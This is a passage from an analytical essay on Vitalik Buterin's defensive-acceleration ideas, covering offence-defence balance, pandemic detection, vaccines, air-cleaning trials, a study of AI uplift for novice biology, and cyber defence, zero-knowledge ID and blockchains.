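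Buterin answered that both sides in biology advance in large steps. A slightly modified Covid virus is much easier to detect than an arbitrary new plague, because defenders already know what to look for. Powerful air purification would be a large step for defence and might cap how fast an airborne disease can spread, while working nanotechnology could be one for offence. On this view, biology can't simply be labelled as favouring offence or defence, and a forecast depends on which step comes next.

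### Dual use and who adopts first

Nielsen expects classifying technologies as offensive or defensive to be very tricky, because most are in some sense dual use, meaning they can both harm and protect. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. He often finds it clearer to ask whose interest something serves, but even that can mislead, since people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe it is for their listeners' own good.

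The same action can also help defenders in one setting and attackers in another. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) applies the idea of a balance to pieces of knowledge, drawing on the legal scholar Swire's work on when disclosure improves security. Swire argued that publishing a program's code tends to help its defenders, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. An army, however, has little to learn from outsiders about where it laid its mines, so it keeps their locations secret. d/acc generally favours openness, but whether openness helps defenders depends on whether outsiders can help with repairs.

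AI makes the balance between offence and defence harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors exploit them. It also cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may tilt it further that way, and it treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. A World Economic Forum survey in the same report asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their defences were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which measures confidence more than the balance itself. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies the factors that spread offensive and defensive uses, and describes the overall balance as unclear and often contentious.

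The best reply to the dual-use objection is that d/acc only needs a comparative claim. A technology can be of some use to attackers and still help defenders far more. Buterin says that tools for living without long supply chains carry a low risk of turning out to be useful for offence, which seems right for something like a vegetable garden. The reply works for clear cases like this, but it doesn't settle whether bug-finding tools favour defence. For those tools, it makes more sense to classify a particular use by particular people than the invention itself.

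A more sweeping objection, that physics favours offence, is true of nuclear weapons but not of every technology. Destroying a place is easier than keeping it in order, and states have often stayed safe by threatening to retaliate rather than by being able to stop an attack. But a longstanding rule of thumb in ground warfare is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through, and encryption protects a message without threatening anyone.

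Even when a tool is equally useful to both sides, the outcome depends on who gets it first. In the toy model, if attackers adopt a new bug finder first and find 90 of the 100 flaws while defenders find 10, the attackers can expect to hold 81 that the defenders don't know about. If defenders adopt it first and the numbers are reversed, the attackers can expect to hold one. Giving defenders a head start would therefore help, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and supporters of d/acc distrust arrangements like a short list of trusted organizations.

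A head start also has limits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens as AI abilities spread from the leading developers to everyone else. The leaders may be able to use their better systems to protect people, but some applications may favour offence regardless. For example, even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The lead also shrinks when a field approaches a ceiling on performance, and the outcome then depends on whether the technology itself favours offence or defence. But if a small lead in intelligence turns into a large lead in offensive power, defenders may not have time to catch up, which is a large part of the worry about short timelines.

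Whether defenders adopt a technology depends partly on money, and Nielsen thinks the essay leaves the question of funding largely unanswered. He reads d/acc as mostly an appeal to values, and doubts that this is enough to pay for a public good such as safety. He asks how the market should change, and gives a carbon price as an example. He says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A culture that rewards builders of defensive technology also has to outlive its founders, and later generations may drop it if their incentives differ. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that funding was one of the two main criticisms he had heard. Funding is a practical problem, so it casts more doubt on whether the programme will succeed than on how it sorts technologies.

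Nielsen doubts that openness spreads power, as part of a wider complaint that d/acc doesn't address the growing divide between toolmakers and everyone else. This divide is difficult to avoid. A village can use solar panels independently, for example, but only a large industrial organization can make them. The best response is probably that owning a panel for twenty years still gives people much more independence than buying power every day, though less than being able to build a replacement.

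### Worlds with no adequate defence

A day after publishing his notes, Nielsen added what he calls his one major concern. Humanity has so far dealt with dangerous technologies through a feedback loop in which worse threats bring stronger responses, as happened with the ozone layer. He sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that loop, and approves. But he fears there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if anyone knew how. The only sensible way to govern those would be for nobody to know how to make them, because it would be too late to respond once the recipe was out.

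Nick Bostrom calls a world that contains such technologies a vulnerable world, and his vulnerable world hypothesis is that we live in one. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if the hypothesis is false, but if it is true, he thinks d/acc is a good start that leaves out the central long-run problem of how to avoid discovering the recipes. Such a recipe would fail the first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions because even full coverage wouldn't stop the attack, so further investment by both sides would help only the attacker.

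One reply is that nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist, while a system for keeping the whole world ignorant of them would certainly be dangerous. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a body powerful enough to stop superintelligence would attract people who want to stop other things, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent, which he supports. Some defences also work against threats nobody has foreseen. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet, for example, would survive many such disasters on Earth.

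In the same interview, Buterin said he was "totally open" to finding, over the next decade, that some specific sectors also have to slow down. That brings him closer to Bostrom's original proposal, which included delaying dangerous technologies, but it doesn't fully address Nielsen's concern. A society that waits for clear evidence of a recipe for ruin may get that evidence by discovering the recipe, so anyone who thinks such recipes are likely has reason to want limits on some research well before the danger is obvious.

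### Whether strong domains can make up for weak ones

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar worry about AI, which Wiblin put to Buterin for 80,000 Hours. If AI greatly speeds up research of every kind, a single line of research that favours offence could be enough to cause extinction or destabilize the world, and we would have to be very lucky for every line to favour defence. Buterin replied that one offence-dominant domain is not a failure in itself, because "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains". He said this had happened many times. For example, cannons made castles obsolete, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours offence more than it did a thousand years ago.

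It is unclear how this would work. A secure phone does nothing for someone who has caught an engineered virus, and a vaccine won't protect a bank from hackers. The example from warfare doesn't help much, because nuclear weapons have made it possible to destroy a country that cannot stop the attack. The main deterrent has been the threat of retaliation, which depends on knowing who attacked. Buterin points out in the 2023 essay that the release of an artificial plague, unlike a nuclear strike, may be impossible to trace.

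The claim is reasonable for limited harms, because gains in one area can offset losses in another. A country that loses much less to fraud and hacking could suffer somewhat worse epidemics and still be better off overall. Harms that end a civilization can't be offset in this way. Suppose that over a century the chance of such a disaster is 10 per cent from biology and, independently, 5 per cent from computers. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Perfect computer security would raise that only to 90 per cent, because the biological risk would remain. The fourth condition in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has the same consequence, since a single gap is enough for an attack to succeed.

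However, a strong domain can protect a weak one when an attack has to pass through both. Buterin gave an example when he said that fixing cybersecurity would remove all the doom scenarios in which an AI hacks things. Similarly, a terrorist who needs to steal a virus's genetic sequence from a laboratory's computers has to get past the laboratory's cyber defence. But that defence makes no difference if the terrorist can design the sequence from published research. Buterin said in 2023 that it was already possible to send off a genetic sequence for synthesis and receive the result within five days.

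His claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. For catastrophic harms, strong defence in one domain makes up for weakness in another only if it blocks a step that the attacker can't avoid. The narrower claim doesn't resolve Wei Dai's concern that AI would open up many separate routes to disaster. It also suggests that people who fear catastrophe should work first on the least defended route, even if progress would be easier elsewhere.

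## Physical defence against disasters and disease

Buterin calls resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defence because of how he expects people would die in a nuclear war. He told 80,000 Hours that most deaths would come from broken supply chains rather than firebombs and radiation, and that basically everyone agrees on this. If so, a country that could feed its people and keep the power on without long-distance trade might save more lives than one that shot down some of the missiles.

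Published famine estimates support the proportions but attribute much of the starvation to failed harvests rather than broken supply chains. In a 2022 Nature Food paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They estimated that a war between Russia and the United States with its allies would kill about 360 million people directly and could starve more than five billion within about two years. They assumed that international food trade would stop, as in Buterin's account, but in their largest scenario cold and darkness would also destroy most of the harvest on local farms. Scientists still dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this. If much less did, the loss of trade, fuel and fertilizer would matter more, and Buterin's description would fit better.

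The cause of a food shortage affects what people should build. Buterin wished for a "Starlink of food", meaning a much greater capacity to produce food independently. Gardens, grain stores and local mills would help a town cut off from deliveries, but they would fail in a winter that lasted for years. Researchers who study food for such disasters therefore look for sources that need little sun, such as seaweed, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator. A coastal village could grow its own seaweed, but turning gas into protein takes a large industrial plant, which fits poorly with Buterin's preference for decentralization.

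Local power is further along, because solar panels and batteries are already ordinary products. But many rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews, unless the owner also has equipment that can run the house separately. In a nuclear winter, soot would reduce the sunlight reaching panels as well as crops, so solar power offers better protection against a storm, a cyberattack on the grid or a conventional war. Satellites can relay internet traffic to a ground station far from the fighting, but the user's dish still needs electricity.

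An attacker can counter interceptors by firing more missiles, but has no equally cheap way to counter a million scattered panels and food stores. These tools are also useful in peacetime, though they would prevent very few of the deaths from the initial blasts. An old objection to civil defence is that a government that expected its population to survive a nuclear war might be slightly readier to risk one. The objection seems weak here, since survival would still mean years of hardship.

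### Detecting an outbreak

Buterin gives disease much more attention. In the pipeline he sketched in 2023, automatic monitoring detects a new pandemic, laboratories design a vaccine against that pathogen, and local plants make it from an open recipe. People take it themselves with a nasal spray or a nebulizer, which turns liquid into a mist. All of this happens within a month, while clean indoor air slows the spread.

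He later applied the idea to an extreme case for 80,000 Hours, in which someone releases a virus that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects, has a long incubation period, and spreads from each case to 18 others. He said that if this happened today, the virus would be in every major city before anyone had worked out how to respond.

Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. Buterin thinks good monitoring of public information might have caught Covid perhaps a month sooner. If infections double every five days, a month contains six doublings, so there are one sixty-fourth as many infections when a response starts a month earlier.

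Testing sewage can give early warning of an outbreak. Infected people shed a virus's genetic material, often before they feel ill, and a sample from a treatment works covers everyone upstream without testing them individually. Laboratories usually look for a known genetic sequence by copying it until there is enough to detect. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage this way, although doctors there had not diagnosed anyone with paralysis from it.

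A new pathogen is harder to find because nobody knows which sequence to look for. A laboratory can instead read all the genetic material in the sample, most of which comes from harmless bacteria, and watch for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week. If one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments can expect to find only ten from the virus. The cost of sequencing therefore largely determines how early such a system can detect a new pathogen.

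EPIWATCH, a system developed by researchers at the University of New South Wales, instead scans news and other public sources in many languages for unusual clusters of illness. Buterin likes this approach because hobbyists as well as governments can take part, which makes it difficult for one government to hide an outbreak. But it can detect an outbreak only after people have fallen ill and somebody has written about it, so it is weakest against a virus with a long incubation period, like the one in his extreme case, and in places where few people post or the state censors what they post. Sewage monitoring can detect some of the outbreaks it misses, although not in homes without sewers.

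Once officials know about an outbreak, individuals need to know whether they are infected. The home test for Covid detects viral proteins and often misses an infection while there is still little virus in the nose. Molecular tests copy the virus's genetic material first, so they can detect much smaller amounts. The standard method, PCR, repeatedly heats and cools the sample in a machine. Newer methods work at a single temperature and need only a small heater, so a cheap home version is plausible.

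In a scene set in 2042, Buterin imagines a pocket tester that needs only a single breath, or 15 minutes of exposure to the air in a room, and can detect a new virus after a software update. Today's molecular tests can't be updated this way because each contains short strands of genetic material that match one target, so somebody has to make and deliver new chemicals for each new virus. Buterin's tester would have to read genetic sequences directly or recognize many kinds of virus with the same hardware.

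### A vaccine within a month

Covid gives a benchmark for the next step. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteers received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks later. American regulators authorized it in December. Designing the vaccine took days, while testing it and building up production took most of the year. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has since set a goal of 100 days, more than three times as long as Buterin allows.

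A one-month timeline would therefore require drastically shorter testing. Regulators already accept a new strain in the annual flu vaccine without repeating large trials of whether it prevents disease, because the rest of the product stays the same. They could do the same for a well-studied vaccine platform when only the part that matches the new pathogen changes. The drawback is that people would learn about rare harms later. A side effect that strikes one recipient in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial with 30,000 volunteers, but it would harm 10,000 people if a billion took the vaccine. Almost anyone would accept that risk for protection against a virus that kills 45 per cent of those it infects, but a healthy young person might reasonably want to wait if the disease were more like Covid.

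The manufacturing problem depends on the kind of vaccine. Buterin mentions two projects, RaDVaC and PopVax, that take different approaches. RaDVaC is a group of scientists who have published designs for nasal vaccines since 2020. The early versions combine short synthetic pieces of viral protein with chitosan, a material extracted from shellfish. A small laboratory can mix these vaccines. The founders tried them on themselves, but that can't show that a vaccine prevents disease.

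PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, develops mRNA vaccines, which instruct the body's own cells to make a viral protein. Billions of doses during the pandemic showed that this approach works. However, mRNA vaccines usually rely on tiny fat particles to carry the instructions into cells, and Buterin would like to avoid this complicated component. Of the two projects, the one with the recipe that is easier to make locally has much less evidence behind it.

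An open recipe solves only part of the trust problem. Outside scientists can inspect the design, but a person using a nose spray needs to know that this batch is pure and contains the right dose. A village that printed its own vaccine would need its own quality control. In his 2025 essay, Buterin reported progress on verifiable open-source vaccines but acknowledged that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary. A year earlier, he had complained that vaccine development in general had stalled once the public stopped wanting to think about Covid.

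He prefers nasal vaccines to injections for a medical reason as well as convenience. The first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms but did much less to stop people from passing the virus on. A nasal vaccine is supposed to build immunity where the virus enters, which could block transmission.

How much that would help depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. If a vaccine blocks transmission completely, the share of people who need it is 1 − 1/R, which is 67 per cent when R is 3 and 94 per cent when R is 18. If clean air first cuts R from 3 to 1.5, the share falls to 33 per cent. A vaccine that blocks only half of transmission would cut R from 3 to only 1.5 even if everyone took it, so the epidemic would keep growing unless something else also reduced the spread. Clean air could allow such a vaccine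 to end the epidemic, so the pipeline relies heavily on air cleaning.

### Cleaning indoor air

Besides opening a window, the two main ways to clear a room's air of infectious viruses are filtration and ultraviolet light. A HEPA filter is a dense mat of fibres that traps virus-carrying particles as a fan pushes air through it. Ultraviolet light damages the virus so that it can't infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers usually shine them across the top of a room or enclose them in a unit. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometres. Research suggests that it is safe to shine on people within regulatory limits, although the lamps can produce ozone, which harms the lungs.

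Both methods do very well in laboratories. In a manufacturer's test, a filter removed more than 99 per cent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes (cited in Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*). In another experiment, ultraviolet light completely stopped the coronavirus from spreading through the air between animals (described in Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*).

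Field studies have also measured contamination instead of illness. *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces* reports that far-UVC reduced contamination in residents' rooms at one care home, and that two hours a day worked as well as four. *Evaluating air cleaner effectiveness in schools* (Janssen, Linde and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in 180 classrooms at 29 Dutch primary schools, with particles and microbes as the outcomes. Such studies can show that a device cleans a real room, but people may still catch a virus elsewhere or at close range.

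The largest of the trials that counted illness found no clear benefit. Hay and colleagues randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable HEPA filters or carry on as usual, each for one winter. Homes in the filter group got up to five units for shared rooms and up to 16 for bedrooms. Staff recorded symptoms every day for 1,158 residents. Residents in homes with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment, the ratio was 0.92, or 8 per cent fewer infections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. That range is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or some harm.

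The homes used the filters as intended, with the typical bedroom unit running on 97 per cent of days. Staff knew which homes had filters, but if that had led staff to report fewer infections there, the filters would have looked more effective than they were. Pandemic precautions may have hidden an effect in the first winter, but that winter supplied only 3 per cent of the data. Among residents without a bedroom filter, those in homes with filters in the shared rooms spent fewer days on antibiotics, but Hay and colleagues suspect this is a false positive because they tested so many outcomes.

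Germicidal ultraviolet light did not clearly reduce respiratory infections in an Australian trial by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025). They divided the shared spaces of four care facilities into matched zones, ran the lamps in one zone but not the other for six weeks, and swapped the zones after a two-week gap. Over seven such cycles, there were 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off, a rate ratio of 0.91 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09).

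A second analysis compared the running totals over all 110 weeks and found 12.2 per cent fewer infections with the lamps on. The researchers added this analysis after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial, and in a running total an early chance difference carries over into every later week. The result justifies another trial but is not strong evidence of a benefit.

A Danish study, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect, but its design can't support that finding. It compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common and residents' rooms. The researchers did not assign the homes at random. Hospital-treated infections were 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms (ratio 0.12, interval 0.04 to 0.34).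 In the home with more lamps, they were 31 per cent lower, but the interval of 0.23 to 2.07 is consistent with no effect.

If the lamps were responsible, more lamps should do more good. The home with the striking result also had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily. The count included urinary infections, which rarely spread through the air. Kristensen and colleagues warn of bias and call for a randomized trial. The study lists the lamps' manufacturer among its affiliations.

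Schools look somewhat more promising. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* followed two Swiss secondary school classes over seven winter weeks and recorded 22 absences for respiratory infection without air cleaners and 13 with them. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.73, but with so few absences the range is wide, from 0.44 to 1.18. The review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* mentions a preprint of a randomized trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where purifiers reduced pollution by 28 per cent and absence by 11 per cent. The drop in absence may not mean fewer infections, because children miss school for many reasons and cleaner air may help those with asthma even if it stops no viruses.

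### Why cleaner rooms may not prevent many infections

In his extreme case, Buterin suggested that filters or ultraviolet light might halve the reproduction number, from 18 to nine or even less. The care-home trials don't support an effect of that size. Their intervals exclude reductions of more than 36 per cent for HEPA filters and more than 23 per cent for ultraviolet light. But both trials tested much weaker air cleaning than he had in mind, and in only some of the places where people catch infections.

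He imagined a room where the average virus particle lasts a minute instead of an hour. If the air mixes evenly, that requires about 60 air changes an hour instead of one. The bedroom filters in the English trial ran on their quietest setting and supplied 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour. In a room of 36 cubic metres, that adds fewer than two air changes an hour. The residents also slept alone, so the filter could protect them only when someone else came in. Hay and colleagues considered stronger filtration but thought residents would not accept the noise and cold draught.

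Far-UVC could come closer to Buterin's figure without a fan. Kristensen and colleagues cite an experiment with airborne bacteria in which far-UVC was equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour, at a range of light levels that includes those in their trial. The technology is therefore worth testing properly, even though their trial provides little evidence about whether it prevents infections.

The route of infection limits what any of these devices can do. If a share s of infections travels through the shared air of treated rooms, and a device removes a fraction r of the virus there, infections fall by roughly s × r. If 30 per cent of infections take that route and the device removes 60 per cent of the virus, the reduction is 18 per cent, which a trial designed to detect a halving would probably miss. A device that removes 90 per cent can halve infections only if at least 56 per cent of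 them take that route. Hay and colleagues point out that nobody knows the share in care homes, where staff wash, dress and feed residents at close range.

A trial in individual buildings could also understate the benefit of cleaning the air across a whole city, because visitors and staff bring infections in from homes, buses and offices that have no filters. If those places had clean air too, fewer people would arrive infected, and the benefit would grow with each round of transmission. This is a reasonable argument for Buterin's hope that rooms everywhere will have filters or ultraviolet light, but the citywide benefit remains a prediction because a trial of a few dozen buildings cannot test it directly.

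Two further trials may provide better evidence on the devices themselves. Cornille and colleagues installed 848 ultraviolet units in 12 French nursing homes. All the units appear to work, but hidden filters block the light in half of the homes during one winter and in the other half during the next, so neither staff nor researchers know which homes are protected. The second winter ended in April 2026. The trial can reliably detect a reduction in severe infections only if it is about half or larger, so another null result would not rule out a smaller benefit. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomized trial of far-UVC in Canadian long-term care.

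Smaller benefits could be worth paying for. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, and that equipping all of England's roughly 15,000 care homes would cost up to £154 million. They see too little evidence to justify this for ordinary winter infections. A government that wanted insurance against a severe pandemic might decide differently, but researchers have not yet demonstrated in people the benefit it would be paying for.

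### The arithmetic of the 2042 scenario

Buterin's 2025 essay describes an imagined pandemic that ends in two months, although simulations suggest it could have been five times worse than Covid. In this scenario, air filtering has already reduced transmission heavily. According to Buterin, the reproduction number then falls below 1 if 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. He gives no other figures.

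Suppose each case would infect 3 others without precautions, clean air halves this to 1.5, and people who follow the advice pass on 60 per cent fewer infections. If 60 per cent of people comply, transmission falls by a further 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The reproduction number is then 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96, so the epidemic shrinks.

It only just does so. The table shows the results for other levels of compliance, and for clean air that reduces transmission by a quarter instead of a half. The last column assumes that rounds of infection are five days apart, so two months contain 12 rounds.

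| Share of people who comply | R if clean air cuts transmission by 50% | R if clean air cuts it by 25% | New infections after two months, compared with the start (50% cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.14 | 1.71 | 4.8 times as many |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.8 times as many |
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.44 | 39% fewer |
| 70% | 0.87 | 1.31 | 81% fewer |
| 80% | 0.78 | 1.17 | 95% fewer |

To stop the epidemic growing, about 56 per cent of people would have to comply if clean air has the stronger effect, and 93 per cent if it has the weaker one. If clean air reduced transmission by only 9 per cent, the central estimate in the Australian trial, the epidemic would keep growing even if everybody complied. A drop in infections in a care home isn't the same as a drop in the reproduction number, but the comparison shows how much the scenario depends on the effect of clean air.

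At a reproduction number (R) of 0.96, infections would take 17 rounds, or about 12 weeks, to fall by half, so the pandemic would still not end in two months. To go from 10,000 new infections per round to fewer than one in that time, R would have to be about 0.46. Even full compliance would only bring R down to 0.6 under these assumptions. For the pandemic to disappear as quickly as Buterin describes, the masks, tests or filters would have to work much better than in this example, or people would have to detect the outbreak while it was still small.

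The calculation is too pessimistic in ignoring that a mask also protects its wearer. If those who comply are also 60 per cent less likely to catch the virus, R falls to about 0.74, and new infections drop by 97 per cent in two months. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that careful and careless people mix evenly, because families and friends tend to share habits. In a group where nobody complied and people mostly met each other, R would stay close to 1.5 and the virus would keep spreading.

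Buterin wants to avoid compulsion, partly because he blames mandates for a lasting political backlash. Passive measures like filters suit that aim because they protect everyone in the room, whatever they believe. But if clean air cut the reproduction number of his extreme virus from 18 to nine, people would still have to prevent 89 per cent of the remaining transmission, which masks and voluntary isolation are very unlikely to achieve. Against such a virus, the plan depends on a vaccine that arrives quickly, blocks transmission and is taken by nearly everyone.

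### How much AI helps a novice make a virus

The need for such a pipeline depends partly on how many people could make a dangerous virus. Language models now outscore experts on some tests of biological knowledge, which raises fears that they could guide a beginner through the work. But written tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work also requires, or the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

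Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, using a harmless stand-in, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

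Access to the models made no measurable difference to the main outcome, the share of people who finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

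Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models probably gave modest help, mostly in getting started. They often supplied wrong sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

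In the internet group, five people with minimal experience and no teacher completed the core steps in eight weeks. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials on an inventory list, which an attacker would have to arrange without arousing suspicion. Still, the result suggests that the skill barrier was lower than many people assume, even before AI.

The trial's reassuring result applies mainly to the models of mid-2025. Later models are considerably more capable, and people have had more practice using them, so the trial's estimate is better treated as a baseline than as a measure of the present danger. Timing also favours the attacker, because a better model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, while filters and lamps have to be installed room by room.

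## Cyber defence and cryptography

Software can spread as fast as the threats it guards against, which gives cyber defence an advantage over air filters. A phone maker can fix a flaw in a billion devices within days, provided their owners install the update. Buterin argued in 2023 that computer security has made progress, although security professionals commonly think it is in a terrible state. His evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone able to break in could rob anonymously. Thieves have taken more than he would like, but most of the hundreds of billions of dollars at stake has survived for over a decade.

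### Containing a break-in

Several of the tools he lists limit what an attacker gains from a single mistake. Users log in with a password by sending a secret to a website, so a convincing fake site can collect it. With hardware login, a phone or security key holds a private key that never leaves it. The site sends a random number, the device signs it together with the site's address, and the site checks the signature. A fake site has a different address, so the real site will reject any signature the fake one collects.

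The private key needs to be stored safely. Many phones contain a small separate processor, with its own operating system, that creates keys and signs with them internally. Malicious software that takes over the rest of the phone can't copy the key, but it may still be able to request a signature, or show the owner one payment while sending the chip a different one to approve. The protection is therefore better if the chip also controls what appears on the screen.

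Browsers treat every web page as potentially hostile and run its code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can't read the computer's files without permission. Buterin welcomes the shift from installed programs to browser applications. WebAssembly, a technology that lets even heavy programs such as Photoshop run inside a web page, has helped this shift. Qubes OS, a hardened operating system for desktop computers, applies similar isolation to the whole machine by running different activities in separate virtual computers, so a malicious attachment opened in one can't access bank details in another. GrapheneOS, for phones, makes common programming errors harder to exploit and lets the owner deny an app access to the network. In 2023 Buterin found GrapheneOS very usable and Qubes somewhat less so.

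These barriers change the contest that Garfinkel and Dafoe model, in which an attacker needs only one gap. With the barriers in place, an attacker may need flaws in the browser, its sandbox and the secure chip at the same time. If the chance of having each is 10 per cent and the flaws are independent, the chance of having all three is one in a thousand. A fault in shared hardware can undermine several barriers together, so the real chance will often be higher.

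A cryptocurrency owner who loses the only key loses the money. A social-recovery wallet addresses this by putting the money under the control of a small program on the blockchain. The owner makes everyday payments with an ordinary key and names several guardians, such as friends, relatives or other devices, who can jointly appoint a new key. If any three of five guardians can act, and a thief has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each one, the thief has about a 0.9 per cent chance of controlling enough to take the money. If each guardian instead has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, an owner who has lost the key has the same 0.9 per cent chance of being unable to recover the money. No company holds a master key, though guardians who know each other might collude.

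### Proving citizenship without giving a name

Weak cyber defence has also reduced people's privacy. Because of spam, a few big providers now run most email, and many sites keep out bots by requiring a login or blocking VPNs, which hide where a visitor is connecting from. In his book *Future Imperfect*, the economist David Friedman predicted that people might lose privacy in the physical world but keep it online through cryptography. Buterin had hoped for that compromise but now considers it far from guaranteed. Zero-knowledge proofs appeal to him because they would let a site exclude bots without identifying its visitors.

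One of his examples is a passport. Most modern passports contain a chip that stores the holder's name, date of birth, nationality and photograph, along with the state's digital signature. Anyone with the state's public key can check the signature, but they ordinarily have to see the data to do so.

Suppose an online poll is open only to French citizens. The voter's phone reads the chip and proves to the poll that it knows some passport data m and a signature s, such that:

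- s is France's valid signature on m
- m gives the holder's nationality as French
- N = H(m, poll), where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random and is practically impossible to reverse

The poll receives N and the proof, but not m or s. To make the proof, the phone turns these conditions into a long list of arithmetic equations and encodes their solution as polynomials. It commits to the polynomials, so it can't change them later, and then shows that the required relation between them holds at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 2^250 possible points, a false claim has less than one chance in 10^69 of passing. The phone also mixes in random values so that what it reveals at that point gives away nothing about the passport.

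The number N stops people from voting twice, because the same passport always produces the same N in the same poll. It produces a different N elsewhere, so two sites can't link their records. But the French government has its citizens' passport data and could calculate N for each of them, which would expose every vote. To prevent this, each passport holder can register once, using a random secret stored only on their phone. Later proofs derive N from the secret and show that the secret belongs to someone on the register. The government could then find out who had registered but not what they did afterwards.

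The scheme still depends on the state. A government that issues false passports can create any number of false citizens, and a thief who copies a chip's data may be able to pass for its owner. In January 2025 Buterin counted zero-knowledge proofs in government ID among the past year's advances. That June he warned that an ID system with one identity per person could threaten anonymity even with such proofs, because a government or employer could force people to reveal their secret, which would expose everything they had done. He preferred several kinds of ID, with none dominant.

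In 2023, a simpler use was already working in Zupass, an app that lets people prove they hold a ticket or membership without revealing which one. The app came from Zuzalu, a temporary community that Buterin started in Montenegro, where hundreds of residents used it. Thousands of visitors later used it at the Ethereum conference Devconnect.

### Blockchains as defence against the operator

A bank keeps its own ledger, so whoever runs or hacks the bank can change it, and a government can order the bank to freeze an account. On a blockchain, the record-keepers have to agree on each change. Ethereum's record-keepers, computers called validators, vote on new batches of transactions, and each vote is weighted by the size of the validator's deposit. A batch becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total deposits vote for it. To make two conflicting versions final, validators with at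 least a third of the deposits would have to vote for both, and the protocol would then destroy those deposits.

Buterin describes the result as a "shared hard drive" that people can use without depending on a central actor. He counts it as defence because it has no single operator for an attacker to compromise or a government to coerce. A blockchain can also deter spam without requiring people to show ID, by making each account or message cost something.

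The map gives blockchains a more prominent place than a neutral survey of computer security probably would, and a sceptic can reasonably suspect that this reflects its author's own field. Most victims of cybercrime lose money or data through deception, stolen passwords and outdated software, which blockchains do nothing to prevent. Blockchains may even make the consequences worse, because fraudulent payments are harder to reverse than at a bank. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. The Ethereum blockchain itself remained intact, and nobody could cancel the payment once the staff had signed it.

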